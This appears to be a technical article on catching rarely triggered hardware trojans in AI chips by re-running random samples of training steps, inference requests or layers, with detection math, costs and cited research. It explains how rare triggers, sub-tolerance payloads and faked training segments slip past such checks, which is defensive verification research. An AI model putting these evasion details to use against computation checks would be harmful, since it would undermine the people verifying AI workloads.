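# Re-running a random sample of AI computation to catch rarely triggered hardware trojans

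## What a dormant hardware trojan is and how re-running work can expose it

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. The kind that worries security researchers most is usually dormant. The chip computes correctly until some condition holds, and then it leaks data, stops working or returns a wrong number. The concern here is wrong numbers from the processors that train and run AI models. One way to look for these trojans is to repeat a random sample of the chip's work on a machine that lacks the trojan and compare the answers. The checker does not need to know what the trojan looks like. But a trojan that seldom acts produces few wrong answers, and a random check can miss all of them.

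### Trigger and payload

A hardware trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, what it does once activated. *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* (Pan and Mishra) gives a small example. An attacker adds three logic gates whose combined output, the trigger signal, becomes 1 only when certain rare signals inside the chip coincide. The trigger signal feeds an XOR gate (a gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ) on one of the circuit's ordinary output wires. The XOR gate passes the correct bit through while the trigger signal is 0 and flips it when the signal is 1.

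Suppose, for example, that the trigger needs three independent signals all to be 1 at once, and each is 1 in a hundredth of cycles. This would happen about once in a million cycles. The effect of the flipped bit depends on its position. Flipping the last bit of a number may make no difference after rounding, while flipping the sign bit makes a positive number negative.

Defective chips also flip bits. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* distinguishes trojans from random faults by intent. This is a fair definition, but nobody can tell from a wrong answer whether the fault was intended.

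Triggers come in many forms, and three of them matter most for sampling:

- A cheat code is a particular input or set of inputs. The added circuit compares passing data with a stored pattern, and an attacker who knows which text produces that pattern can send it at will.
- A trigger can also depend on one model, or one layer of a model. Matrix sizes differ between models, so a circuit that looks for one unusual size would fire on the model that uses it and stay silent on the rest.
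- A time bomb is a date, an elapsed time or a number of operations. A counter is enough to build one.

Dormant trojans differ in their trigger rate, q, which is the share of the chip's work on which the trojan fires. For a cheat code, q may be tiny. For a time bomb, q can be exactly zero for two years and 100% from then on, so past checks that found nothing are no evidence about next month. *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) also lists triggers that depend on physical conditions such as temperature or supply voltage.

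### Where a trojan can enter

Engineers describe a chip's logic as text, in a language such as Verilog, and often buy some blocks of that description from other firms. Software then translates the text into a list of logic gates, a step called logic synthesis that is roughly like compiling a program. More software places and wires the gates, and a foundry, usually a separate company, manufactures the chip from the resulting layout file. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, treats every contact between the design and an outside party or tool as a vulnerability.

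A trojan can be inserted at many points in a chip's design and manufacture. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues reproduce a list of seven threat models, which includes a corrupted design tool and a rogue employee. A buyer of off-the-shelf chips is in the worst position on the list, because the block vendor, the chip developer and the foundry are all untrusted. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) names third-party blocks and outsourced fabrication as growing risks for neural-network chips.

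The change can be nearly invisible. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared electron-microscope images of standard cells, the ready-made building blocks of digital chips, across four manufacturing generations from 90 to 28 nanometres. In every generation they found cells that look the same but compute different functions, mostly pairs in which one is the inverse of the other, such as XOR and XNOR. The problem was markedly worse at 28 nanometres. They acknowledge that more expensive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs, but high-resolution inspection of this kind usually destroys the chip, so a buyer cannot use it on the chips it intends to run. A single person with access to the layout files could swap one cell for another, and Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to build a backdoor into a small processor core. A software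 update cannot remove a trojan from the silicon.

### The spot check, step by step

An AI chip's work divides naturally into pieces. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer is a stage of calculation that typically multiplies the numbers it receives by the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Activations are the numbers one layer passes to the next. Logits are the scores the last layer gives to the possible answers, which in a language model are the possible next words or word fragments. A training step runs a batch of examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An inference request is one query to a finished model, including the computation of the reply.

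A training step, an inference request or a single layer of either can serve as the unit of work, the piece that a checker draws and repeats. A corrupted unit is one whose result the trojan changed. The check then runs in this order:

1. The operator records what another machine would need to repeat each unit: the inputs, the weights at the start, the random seeds (starting values from which software derives its random choices) and the outputs. To check a single layer, it must also have the activations that went into that layer.
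2. The operator fixes the record, by storing it or a cryptographic fingerprint of it where the suspect machine cannot change it afterwards.
3. Only now does the operator draw the sample, with randomness that the chip cannot predict. The share it draws is the sampled fraction, p. A rule such as "every thousandth request" will not do, since a counter on the chip could keep the trojan silent on exactly those requests.
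4. Trusted hardware, meaning a machine that the operator assumes to be free of the trojan, repeats the chosen units from the recorded starting point.
5. The operator compares the two results and accepts differences up to a tolerance.
6. If a difference exceeds the tolerance, the operator investigates. It can repeat the unit on the suspect chip and on a second trusted machine, keep the input that caused the trouble, and take the chip out of service.

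The comparison needs a tolerance because untampered machines can produce slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. Different chips and software add numbers in different orders. A payload that shifts a result by less than the tolerance will pass the check. The sensitivity, s, is the probability that re-running a corrupted unit reveals the corruption.

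A mismatch between two machines' results does not show malice. If the suspect chip repeats the same error on the same input, a temporary glitch becomes unlikely, but a permanent defect could still be the cause. If the error does not return, a trojan is still possible, because the trigger may have been a counter reaching a certain value, and the counter has since moved past it.

The trusted machine only has to produce the right answer and doesn't need to set off the trojan, so re-running real work also works against triggers nobody has guessed, including temperature. This is its main advantage over searching for the trigger.

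Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If the trojan corrupts step 50,000, the trusted machine re-runs step 50,001 from the same wrong weights as the original run, and the two results agree. The damage stays in the model, and only re-running step 50,000 can reveal where it came from.

### What the check takes for granted

The operator is honest here and only the chip is suspect, but the record used for the re-run must also be accurate. It may be wrong if a trojan alters an input before anyone copies it, or if the suspect chip computes the fingerprint of its own output. It is safer to have other parts of the system copy the data as it enters and leaves the chip. Random seeds should also come from outside the suspect chip, because a trojan can supply a bad seed and the re-run will then repeat the bad choice.

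The assumption about trusted hardware is probably the hardest to meet. If both machines carry the same trojan and it triggers on both, they make the same error and the comparison misses it. A change to the layout file or the manufacturing masks affects every chip the foundry makes from them, so a second card from the same product line is a poor choice. It might still expose a trojan triggered by a count of operations, if the two cards have done different amounts of work. A chip from another maker avoids the shared masks, but its rounding differs more, so the operator has to accept a wider tolerance, which hides larger payloads.

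Most papers on re-running AI computation are about catching an operator who substitutes a cheaper model, skips training steps or lies about what it ran. Many of the same methods apply to trojans, but the two adversaries behave differently. A dishonest operator can forge records and change tactics from week to week, whereas a trojan does only what its designer built into it. But an operator who cheats to save money has to cheat on a sizeable share of the work, while a trojan's designer may want only one wrong answer in a billion. A random sample easily large enough to catch that operator can be close to useless against a trojan that triggers so rarely.

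Spot checks in service also differ from tests before deployment, where the tester has to choose the inputs. As Lee and colleagues note, a careful attacker evades such tests by making the trigger rare. A time bomb set for next year also won't go off on the test bench unless the tester happens to advance the right clock or counter. In service, the real workload supplies the inputs, and if the trigger fires, it produces a wrong result that a spot check could find.

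Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, proposed chips with built-in features that detect trojans both during testing and in use. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues doubt that buyers could get such chips, since a manufacturer is unlikely to change a production line for one customer. Re-running requires nothing from the manufacturer, but it uses computing time and storage.

Attestation does not rule out a hardware trojan either. Some AI processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, describes the TEE in Nvidia's H100, whose root of trust is on the chip itself. This proof is useful evidence about the software but much weaker evidence about the circuit, because it comes from the same silicon that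 is under suspicion.

Comparing results also misses whole classes of payload. Researchers at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) had a chip made with four trojans that leak secret bits by varying how much power the chip draws. These trojans could leak the secret even if every result were correct. Comparison would also miss a payload that gives an intruder extra privileges, like the backdoor of Dorschel and colleagues, as long as the intruder doesn't alter the recorded results. A trojan that drains a battery or shuts a machine down would need other monitoring too, though a shutdown is hard to miss.

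### The public record of real trojans

Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that hardware trojans "have not been reported in the wild". John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that he knew of no openly documented case of a maliciously implanted backdoor. He added that hardware firms are more secretive than software firms, so a lack of public reports does not mean there have been no cases.

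There are disputed claims of backdoors in real chips. Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* reports that Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs announced the "first real-world detection of a backdoor" in a microchip. The weakness let them reprogram supposedly secure memory. The manufacturer, Microsemi, said it could neither confirm nor deny the finding. In the public code repository *rosenbridge*, xoreaxeaxeax claims that some x86 processors, the family that runs most PCs, have hardware backdoors. Both claims concern hidden ways into a chip, not a payload that corrupts arithmetic. Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues (2015), in *Interdiction in Practice Hardware Trojan Against a High-Security USB Flash Drive*, demonstrated an attack by inserting their own trojan into a commercial product, altering the file that configures its reprogrammable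 chip.

The closest thing to a large real case came in October 2026 and involved hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency. The French maker Ledger said that wallets from one reseller in Southeast Asia contained implants. Martin (2026) reported in *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* that the implants read the owner's 24-word recovery phrase off the screen and sent it out over a mobile connection. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, cites the research company Bitquery's estimate that about $102 million was taken from some 315 accounts; Ledger had not confirmed a total. A customer in Germany also reported implants in two wallets from a large electronics chain.

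Zetter (2026) reported in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* that the hardware hacker Joe Grand then said he had found implants in two wallets from Ledger's competitor Trezor and had told the company in August. Trezor had just said publicly that it had no evidence of any compromise. Antipov (2026) wrote in *В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы* that someone had replaced the microcontroller in both devices with one running altered firmware. Instead of a random recovery phrase, the altered firmware issued one of about a dozen phrases that the thieves already knew.

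Thieves added parts to the Ledger devices and replaced a whole chip in the Trezor ones. These are not hardware trojans in the strict sense, since nobody altered the circuit of a genuine chip. But they show that people will tamper with hardware on its way to the buyer when they can profit from it, and that authenticity checks can miss the tampering. Ledger warned that its tampered wallets might still pass, because the implants left the security chip intact. The replacement chip in the Trezor devices first presented a copy of the genuine firmware to the checking program and then ran its own. Comparing results would also have had trouble detecting the tampering, because the Ledger implants changed no result, and a recovery phrase is supposed to be random, so there is no correct value to compare it with.

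No trojan that corrupts computation has been publicly confirmed in deployed hardware, so there is no public measurement of how often such trojans trigger. This is only weak evidence that they are absent, because a well-made trojan would go undetected. Anyone planning a spot check therefore has to choose what fraction of the work to re-run without knowing how often a trojan would trigger, and can only calculate which trigger rates a given amount of checking would catch.

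## Calculating what a uniform random sample catches

Under uniform sampling, the operator re-runs each unit of work with the same probability, regardless of its contents or the results of earlier checks. How well this catches a trojan depends mostly on how many units the trojan corrupts and what share of units the operator re-runs. The math is simple, but some of its consequences are easy to get wrong, especially for trojans that rarely trigger.

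### The chance of at least one catch

Suppose the operator decides about each unit separately and re-runs it with probability p. Suppose also, for the moment, that re-running a corrupted unit always exposes the error. The check then misses any one corrupted unit with probability 1 − p. The decisions are independent, so it misses all k corrupted units with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

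1 − (1 − p)^k

One catch is usually enough, because the operator will then investigate the chip.

The formula holds for any pattern of firing, whether the k corrupted units are consecutive or scattered over a year, because the independence comes from the operator's random draw and not from the trojan. The formula does require that the trojan cannot predict the draw.

If an operator re-runs a random 1% of the steps in a training run, the check has a 1% chance of catching a trojan that corrupts one step and a 9.6% chance of catching one that corrupts ten. The chance reaches 50% at 69 corrupted steps and 95% at 299.

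| Corrupted steps (k) | Chance of a catch at p = 0.1% | At p = 1% | At p = 10% | p needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% | 26% |
| 69 | 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% | 4.2% |
| 299 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The last column comes from solving the formula for p, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k). For a 95% chance of catching a trojan that fires once, the operator has to re-run 95% of the work. If it fires ten times, re-running 26% is enough, which is still a lot of computing.

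In a run of 100,000 steps, 299 corrupted steps are 0.3% of the total, so a 1% check works well even against a trojan that fires on a small share of the steps. But a designer who expects a 1% check and accepts a 5% risk of exposure can still corrupt five steps, with a 4.9% chance of being caught. Five steps may or may not be enough to do damage.

### Drawing a fixed number of units

Instead of deciding about each unit separately, the operator can draw exactly n of the N units, without repeats. The first draw misses the corrupted units with probability (N − k)/N. If it does miss, one clean unit has left the pool, so the next draw misses with the slightly lower probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for n draws. The chance of at least one catch is

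1 − [(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider a case in which an attacker has corrupted 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation. Re-running ten blocks chosen at random catches the attacker about 65% of the time. Deciding separately whether to re-run each block, with a 1% chance for each, would catch the attacker 63% of the time. A fixed-size sample never does worse than separate decisions with the same average sample size, because chance cannot make the sample unusually small. But the gain is small, and there is none when only one block is corrupted. Both methods then catch it with probability n/N, where n is the average number of blocks re-run and N is the total.

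Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, give bounds that are easier to use than the product. With n re-runs, the chance of a catch lies between 1 − e^(−nk/N) and nk/N. A 95% chance therefore takes at least 0.95 × N/k re-runs, and about 3 × N/k always suffice (3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly). Liu and Tsai study compressed model files, where a checker can recompute a sample of blocks from the original model. For a file of 27 million blocks with 100 altered, the necessary sample for a 95% chance is between about 260,000 and 810,000 blocks. As the number of altered blocks falls towards one, the necessary sample approaches the whole file, so they recommend recomputing the whole file where possible.

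A sample of fixed size n has a weakness if a cheat can watch the draws. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking that a scientist really carried out a claimed training run. If the system reveals its draws as the run proceeds, a cheat can count them and safely fake the rest of the run once all n have appeared. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently whether to check each segment, so that past draws reveal nothing about later ones. A trojan in a chip would have more difficulty tracking which units the operator has drawn, but independent decisions reduce detection so little that they seem the better default.

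### Errors that a re-run can miss

A corrupted unit exposes the trojan only if the operator re-runs it, with probability p, and the difference then exceeds the tolerance, with probability s (the sensitivity). The two together have probability ps, so the formula becomes

1 − (1 − ps)^k

At p = 1%, a sensitivity s of 50% raises the number of corrupted steps needed for a 95% chance of catching the trojan from 299 to 598, and a sensitivity of 10% raises it to 2,995. If the trojan fires only once, the chance of catching it is ps. This cannot exceed s, so if s is below 95%, even re-running all the work does not give a 95% chance.

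The formula gives every re-run of a corrupted unit an independent chance of exposing the error. This is reasonable when the size of the error varies from unit to unit, as with a flipped bit whose effect depends on the numbers around it, but wrong for a payload that always adds the same small error, because either every re-run shows it or none does. If an operator sets s at 50% because about half of all plausible payloads would exceed the tolerance, the formula gives a 78% chance of a catch for 299 corrupted steps at p = 1%. The true chance is about 48%, and more corrupted steps can never raise it above 50%. A designer who knows the tolerance would presumably choose a payload that stays within it, if so small an error can still serve the trojan's purpose.

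Jin and colleagues looked for small changes to a model's activations that would alter its output. When the computation used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, many of these changes were no larger than the ordinary difference between two honest machines' results. Switching to 32-bit numbers shrank that ordinary difference by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which left a clear gap between it and the changes that altered the output. Corrupting a model's parameters during training took much larger changes, well above the ordinary difference even in bfloat16.

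A loose tolerance can also let through large errors. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, training had stopped 35 steps into a 50-step segment, and the remaining 15 steps were fake. The re-run differed from the record by 58% of the distance the model had moved in that segment. The tolerance for that run was 65%, so the segment passed.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. Its system re-runs random training steps inside a trusted execution environment on the main processor, adds up the small differences it accepts, and stops the run if the total exceeds a budget. This would expose a payload that stays just under the tolerance on every step, as long as differences on untampered hardware are usually much smaller than the tolerance. It would not expose a payload the size of ordinary rounding error.

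### From the number of firings to the trigger rate

An operator will rarely have any idea of k. It is often easier to reason about the trigger rate, q. If the trojan fires on each unit independently with probability q, then a given unit leads to a catch with probability spq: the trojan has to fire, the operator has to re-run the unit, and the difference has to show. Over N units, the chance of no catch at all is (1 − spq)^N, which is very close to e^(−spqN) when spq is small. The chance of a catch is therefore about

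1 − exp(−spqN)

The product spqN is the average number of mismatches the checks will find. An average of 0.7 gives a 50% chance of finding at least one, 3 gives 95%, and 4.6 gives 99%.

Since pN is the number of re-runs, the formula depends on how many units the operator re-runs, not on what share of the work they make up. This is an old point in cloud storage, where a customer wants to check that a provider has kept a file intact without downloading it. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that if the provider has damaged 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks reveals the damage with more than 99% probability. About 460 checks would also be enough for a file of ten million blocks if 1% of them were damaged.

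That condition matters a great deal for trojans. If a single block of the 10,000 is bad, 460 checks find it only 4.6% of the time, and Ateniese and colleagues call plain spot checks unsatisfactory in such cases. A larger N helps only if the trojan keeps firing. Suppose a training run grows from 100,000 to a million steps while p stays at 1%. A trojan that fires on one step in a thousand then corrupts 1,000 steps instead of 100, and the chance of catching it rises from 63% to over 99.9%. For a trojan that corrupts exactly ten steps and then stops, the chance stays at 9.6%, even though the operator re-runs 10,000 steps instead of 1,000. If the operator still re-runs only 1,000 steps, p falls to 0.1% and the chance drops to 1%.

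For a given re-run rate, the chance of catching an attacker depends on the number of corrupted steps, which is easy to confuse with the fraction corrupted. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) proposes re-running randomly chosen training steps in a trusted part of the processor. According to the paper, re-running about 10% of the steps gives a more than 99.9% chance of catching an attacker who tampers with five steps in 100,000. By the paper's own formula, that takes a run of about 1.4 million steps, of which the attacker corrupts around 70. In a run of only 100,000 steps, the attacker corrupts five, and re-running 10% has a 41% chance of catching at least one of them.

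The formula agrees roughly with experiment when the corruption is widespread. Nguyen and colleagues faked part of the training of small neural networks, with up to 500,000 parameters, and re-ran ten random segments of each run. When 10% of a run was fake, at most 35% of runs should have passed by the formula, and 31–49% did, depending on the type of network. When 30% was fake, the limit was 3% and 2–4% passed. When 50% was fake, the limit was 0.1% and none passed. The 49% is well above the limit, but this seems to be mostly bad luck, because in all but one of those passes none of the ten draws had landed on a fake segment. By the formula, catching 95% of runs that are 10% fake takes 29 segments. If only one segment were tampered with, ten draws would catch it only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run.

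The assumption that the trojan fires independently each time may well be false. A trojan that fires in one large burst every few years can have the same average rate as one that fires steadily, but most of the time there is nothing for the sample to catch.

### A billion requests a day

Suppose an AI service answers a billion requests a day, and the operator re-runs 0.1% of them, or a million a day. A trojan fires on one request in a billion, or once a day on average. Suppose also that re-running a corrupted request always exposes the trojan.

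The average is then 0.001 × 1 catches per day, or one catch every thousand days. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one catch takes three times as long, about 3,000 days or a little over eight years. After one year the chance is 31%. The operator may well have replaced the chip by the time the check finds anything.

Re-running 1% of the requests shortens the wait to 300 days but requires ten million re-runs a day. Re-running every request shortens it to three days. Some wait remains because a trojan that fires once a day on average will sometimes not fire for a day or two.

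The table keeps the 0.1% check and varies the trigger rate.

| Trigger rate (q) | Wrong answers | Time to a 95% chance of a catch | Wrong answers by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 million a day | 4 minutes | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 a day | 3 days | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 a day | 3,000 days | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 every 1,000 days | 8,200 years | about 3,000 |

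The last column is the same in every row because users receive about 3/p wrong answers before the chance of a catch reaches 95%, whatever the trigger rate. If the trigger is rarer, the same number of wrong answers is spread over a longer time.

For a cheat code, the trigger rate depends on how often somebody sends the triggering input. If an attacker sends it once a day, the operator faces the eight-year wait. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can send it once, and the operator then has a 0.1% chance of catching it, however long the operator keeps checking.

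### The bound from clean re-runs

The calculation so far assumes a known trojan, but an operator usually has only a set of re-runs that all matched and wants to know what they show. Suppose that n random re-runs show no mismatch and that s = 1. If the trojan fired at rate q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives q ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

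A million clean re-runs therefore bound the error rate at about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. At a billion requests a day, that bound still allows up to about 3,000 wrong answers a day. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the operator would need three billion clean re-runs, which would take about 3,000 days at a million a day.

If the sensitivity s is below 1, the bound becomes 3/(sn), and at s = 0 there is no bound. At s = 10%, the same million re-runs are consistent with up to 30,000 wrong answers a day.

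The 95% means that at least 95% of such samples would have exposed a trojan with a higher trigger rate. It is not the probability that the chip is clean. A sample of a million requests comes back clean 99.9% of the time if the chip has a trojan that fires on one request in a billion, and always if it has no trojan, so a clean result should barely change anyone's opinion about whether such a trojan is present.

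The bound also covers only the kind of work the operator sampled, during the sampling period. If nobody sent the cheat code then, the operator has learned nothing about it. For a time bomb, only re-runs made after the trigger date count, and the operator doesn't know that date.

### Re-running single layers

Re-running a whole training step of a large model may need more memory than the trusted machine has. The operator can re-run single layers instead. The unit of work is then a layer-step, one layer's share of one step, and there are many more layer-steps than steps. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and the operator picks 1% of the steps and re-runs one random layer in each. This covers 1/100 × 1/100 of the work, or one layer-step in 10,000.

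If the trojan corrupts one layer in one step, the check has a 0.01% chance of catching it. The trojan must fire this way about 7,000 times before the check has an even chance of catching it at least once, and about 30,000 times for a 95% chance. If the operator re-runs whole steps instead, a 95% chance takes 299 firings. The check uses a hundredth of the compute that re-running whole steps does, if the layers are of similar size, so the chance of catching a single firing falls in proportion to the compute.

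*PrivaDE* (2025), a system for checking how a model evaluates data offered for sale, uses the same calculation in a proof. The checker audits some data points and, for each one, a random subset of the layers. If someone has cheated by altering a single layer's weights, auditing an affected point reveals the change with a probability at least equal to the share of layers checked, which corresponds to s in the formula. According to the proof, a falsified activation is easier to find because it conflicts with the layers before and after it. A hardware trojan's wrong output doesn't conflict with the next layer, because that layer actually uses it as input, so only re-running the corrupted layer shows a mismatch.

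For a fixed amount of computing, it is better to spread the checks over many steps. An operator who can re-run 0.01% of a 100-layer model's computation could check one randomly chosen layer in 1% of the steps, or all 100 layers in 0.01% of the steps. Both plans have a 0.01% chance of catching a trojan that corrupts one layer in one step. If the trojan corrupts every layer in that step, the spread-out plan has a 1% chance of catching it, while the concentrated plan still has a 0.01% chance. Spreading the checks requires more records, because the operator needs the activations and, in training, the gradients (the signals used to adjust each layer's weights) at the boundary of every layer that might be selected.

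The operator also has to choose the layer at random. If the operator always re-ran layer 12, the checks would never catch a trojan that acts only in layer 40.

Jin and colleagues divide a training run into a grid, in which each block covers a few consecutive layers over a few consecutive steps. Rounding differences build up less in smaller blocks, so the tolerance can be tighter and the sensitivity higher. Tampering that spreads over several layers also touches more blocks when the blocks are smaller. If an attacker modifies 10% of the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter language model in a single step, re-running half of the blocks catches the tampering 50% of the time with four-layer blocks and about 75% of the time with two-layer blocks. A trojan confined to one layer touches one block at either size, so smaller blocks help catch it only by allowing a tighter tolerance.

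### Triggers that depend on a date

A time bomb that corrupts everything after its date is the easiest trojan to catch. Each unit after the date has a chance p of exposing it, so the first catch comes after 1/p units on average, or 100 units at p = 1%. Half the time it comes within 69 units, and 95% of the time within 299. If each unit is a training step that takes ten seconds, 100 units take about 17 minutes. In the service with a billion requests a day, where p is 0.1%, the average wait is 1,000 requests, or less than a tenth of a second of traffic. The operator will learn of it a little later, when the trusted machine has finished the re-run.

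A time bomb that fires once, on one unit, is among the hardest trojans to catch. At p = 1%, the check catches it 1% of the time, and waiting longer doesn't help. The chance rises with the number of units a trojan corrupts before it stops. If it corrupts 50 units, the check catches it about 40% of the time.

A designer can also combine a date with a second condition, so that the trojan can fire only from that date on, at rate q. The average wait after the date is 1/(spq) units.

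Some errors persist after the trojan has acted, which may give the operator more chances to catch them, depending on the record. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes a program that looks for corruption in a model-serving system by checking randomly chosen slots out of 1,024. According to the paper, a 99% chance of finding one permanently corrupted slot takes 148 rounds of 32 slots, or 19 rounds of 256. (The program can draw the same slot twice in the same round. Without those repeats, 17 rounds of 256 would be enough.) Each round is a new chance because the slot still holds a wrong value when the program checks it again. A training run gives no such repeated chances, because the steps after the corrupted one re-run without a mismatch.

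### The cost of checking

If the trusted machine takes r times as long per unit as the suspect chip, then re-running a share p of the work adds

p × r

to the machine time, measured as a multiple of the original work. Ge and colleagues, for example, found that training language models entirely inside a trusted processor was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower than on ordinary graphics processors. With r = 9, re-running 1% of the steps costs 9% extra machine time. This is only a first estimate of the bill, since an hour on one kind of machine may cost much more than an hour on another.

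Combining this with the table for training steps gives the cost of a 95% chance of catching the trojan. At r = 9, the re-runs cost 9% as much as the original work for a trojan that fires 299 times, 2.3 times as much for one that fires ten times, and almost nine times as much for one that fires once. In that last case, the operator might as well run everything on the trusted machine and not use the suspect chip. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues take running everything on trusted hardware as their baseline, against which sampling cuts the cost by a factor of about 1/p.

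The operator must also record every unit, because the sample is drawn afterwards. In Jin and colleagues' system, keeping these records lengthened training by 11% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model. At low values of p, this overhead can exceed that of the re-runs, so checking 1% of units instead of 0.1% may add less to the total than one would expect.

### Harm before the first catch

A trojan that is very likely to be caught eventually can still corrupt many units first. If it keeps firing, the average number of corrupted units up to and including the first catch is 1/(ps), regardless of the trigger rate. With s = 1, this is 100 units at p = 1% and 1,000 at p = 0.1%. Doubling the sampled fraction halves this average but doubles the compute needed for re-runs.

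The average is a useful guide when each wrong result does a small and similar amount of harm. It is of little use when one wrong result is enough to cause serious harm, for example in a system that approves a large payment. Spot checks normally run after the service sends its answer, so even re-running every request would not stop the first wrong answer unless the service held each answer until its check finished.

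When a re-run catches a trojan during training, the operator has a damaged model and an unknown number of earlier corrupted steps. If the trojan corrupts every step after a certain date, the operator can find the first corrupted step by binary search. They re-run the step halfway through the record, then the step halfway through whichever half contains the first corrupted step, and so on. This takes about 20 re-runs for a record of a million steps. If the trojan fires only occasionally, binary search doesn't work, and the operator has to re-run every step from the beginning or go back to a copy of the model saved before the chip was in use.

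Ateniese and colleagues write the probability of a successful attack as the probability of damage times the probability of no detection. An operator can therefore lower it without catching more corruption, by making a small number of corrupted units harmless. In cloud storage, they do this by adding redundant data from which the customer can repair a few bad blocks. An attacker then has to damage many blocks to destroy anything, which random checks are likely to detect. With reasonable settings, this improved their guarantee by eight orders of magnitude.

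Training has no exact counterpart to this repair, but Asvadishirehjini and colleagues use a similar idea. They concede that in theory an attacker could succeed by altering a single unrestricted update to the weights, so their system clips every update to a narrow range. An attacker then has to tamper with many steps to plant a backdoor. Ge and colleagues deliberately tolerate a small number of bad steps. They study training that adds noise to protect the privacy of individual records, where the attacker is a company that wants a more accurate model than the noise allows. In their tests, tampering with up to 50 steps gained this attacker little, so they chose 50 as their threshold. They say that this is no guarantee against other kinds of sparse attack. Their tests don't cover a trojan designer who wants one particular wrong answer and doesn't care about accuracy.

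## What has been proved about testing chips that may contain trojans

The calculations for uniform sampling assume that trusted hardware keeps checking the chip the whole time the chip is in service. Cryptographers have mostly studied a harder problem, in which the buyer can compare a chip with a trusted reference only before using it. They have proved how rarely a trojan must fire to pass such tests, and that no amount of testing before use can rule out a time bomb. They have also found that combining untrusted chips, or hiding the inputs from them, does better under certain conditions.

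### A game between buyer and attacker

Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, define security through a game against an attacker who makes the chips:

1. The attacker chooses the function that the chips should compute and builds them in any way they like.
2. In the test phase, the buyer runs each chip on up to T inputs and compares the answers with those of a trusted implementation. A single mismatch means that the attacker loses.
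3. In the deployment phase, the trusted implementation is gone. A small trusted circuit, the master, passes each of Q inputs to one or more of the chips and returns an answer. If it raises an alarm, the attacker loses.
4. The attacker wins if there was no alarm and at least a given share of the Q answers was wrong.

A design is (win, wrng)-secure if every attacker has a probability below win of making at least a fraction wrng of the answers wrong without being detected. If a design is (0.05, 0.001)-secure, for example, an attacker has less than a 5% chance of making at least 0.1% of the answers wrong without being detected.

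The game leaves out some attacks. The trojan can use only the chip's ordinary inputs and outputs, which rules out temperature triggers. The inputs in deployment are also independent random draws from the same distribution as the test inputs. Małgorzata Gałązka, a co-author of the paper, notes in her thesis, *Provable countermeasures against Hardware Trojans* (2024), that the attacker is therefore not allowed to influence the chip's inputs in deployment. This excludes the simplest use of a cheat code, in which someone deliberately sends it to the chip.

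### Why T tests cannot rule out a trigger rate of 1/T

Suppose the attacker picks a random set of trigger inputs that makes up 1/T of all possible inputs, and the chip answers wrongly on exactly those. The chance that the trojan survives T tests follows in three steps:

- One random test input misses the trigger set with probability 1 − 1/T.
- The test inputs are independent, so all T of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/T)^T.
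- For large T, the natural logarithm of 1 − 1/T is very close to −1/T. Multiplying by T gives −1, so the probability is close to e^(−1), or 36.8%.

The probability that a chip with an error rate of 1 in T passes T tests hardly depends on T. It is 36.6% for a hundred tests and 36.8% for a million. A chip that passes a million tests with an error rate of one in a million, and then answers a billion requests a day, will get about a thousand of them wrong daily.

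An attacker can improve the odds by making the trigger rarer. At a trigger rate of 1/(20T), the trojan survives with about 95% probability.

Buying several chips from the same attacker barely changes this limit. If all the chips have the same trigger set, comparing them reveals nothing. Testing m chips on different inputs gives the buyer mT tests instead of T, but this lowers the trigger rate that can escape detection only by a factor of m. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the limit holds even for a master with unlimited computing power. Their proof assumes that the test phase passes no information to the master, because a long enough message could contain every correct answer.

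### The time-bomb theorem

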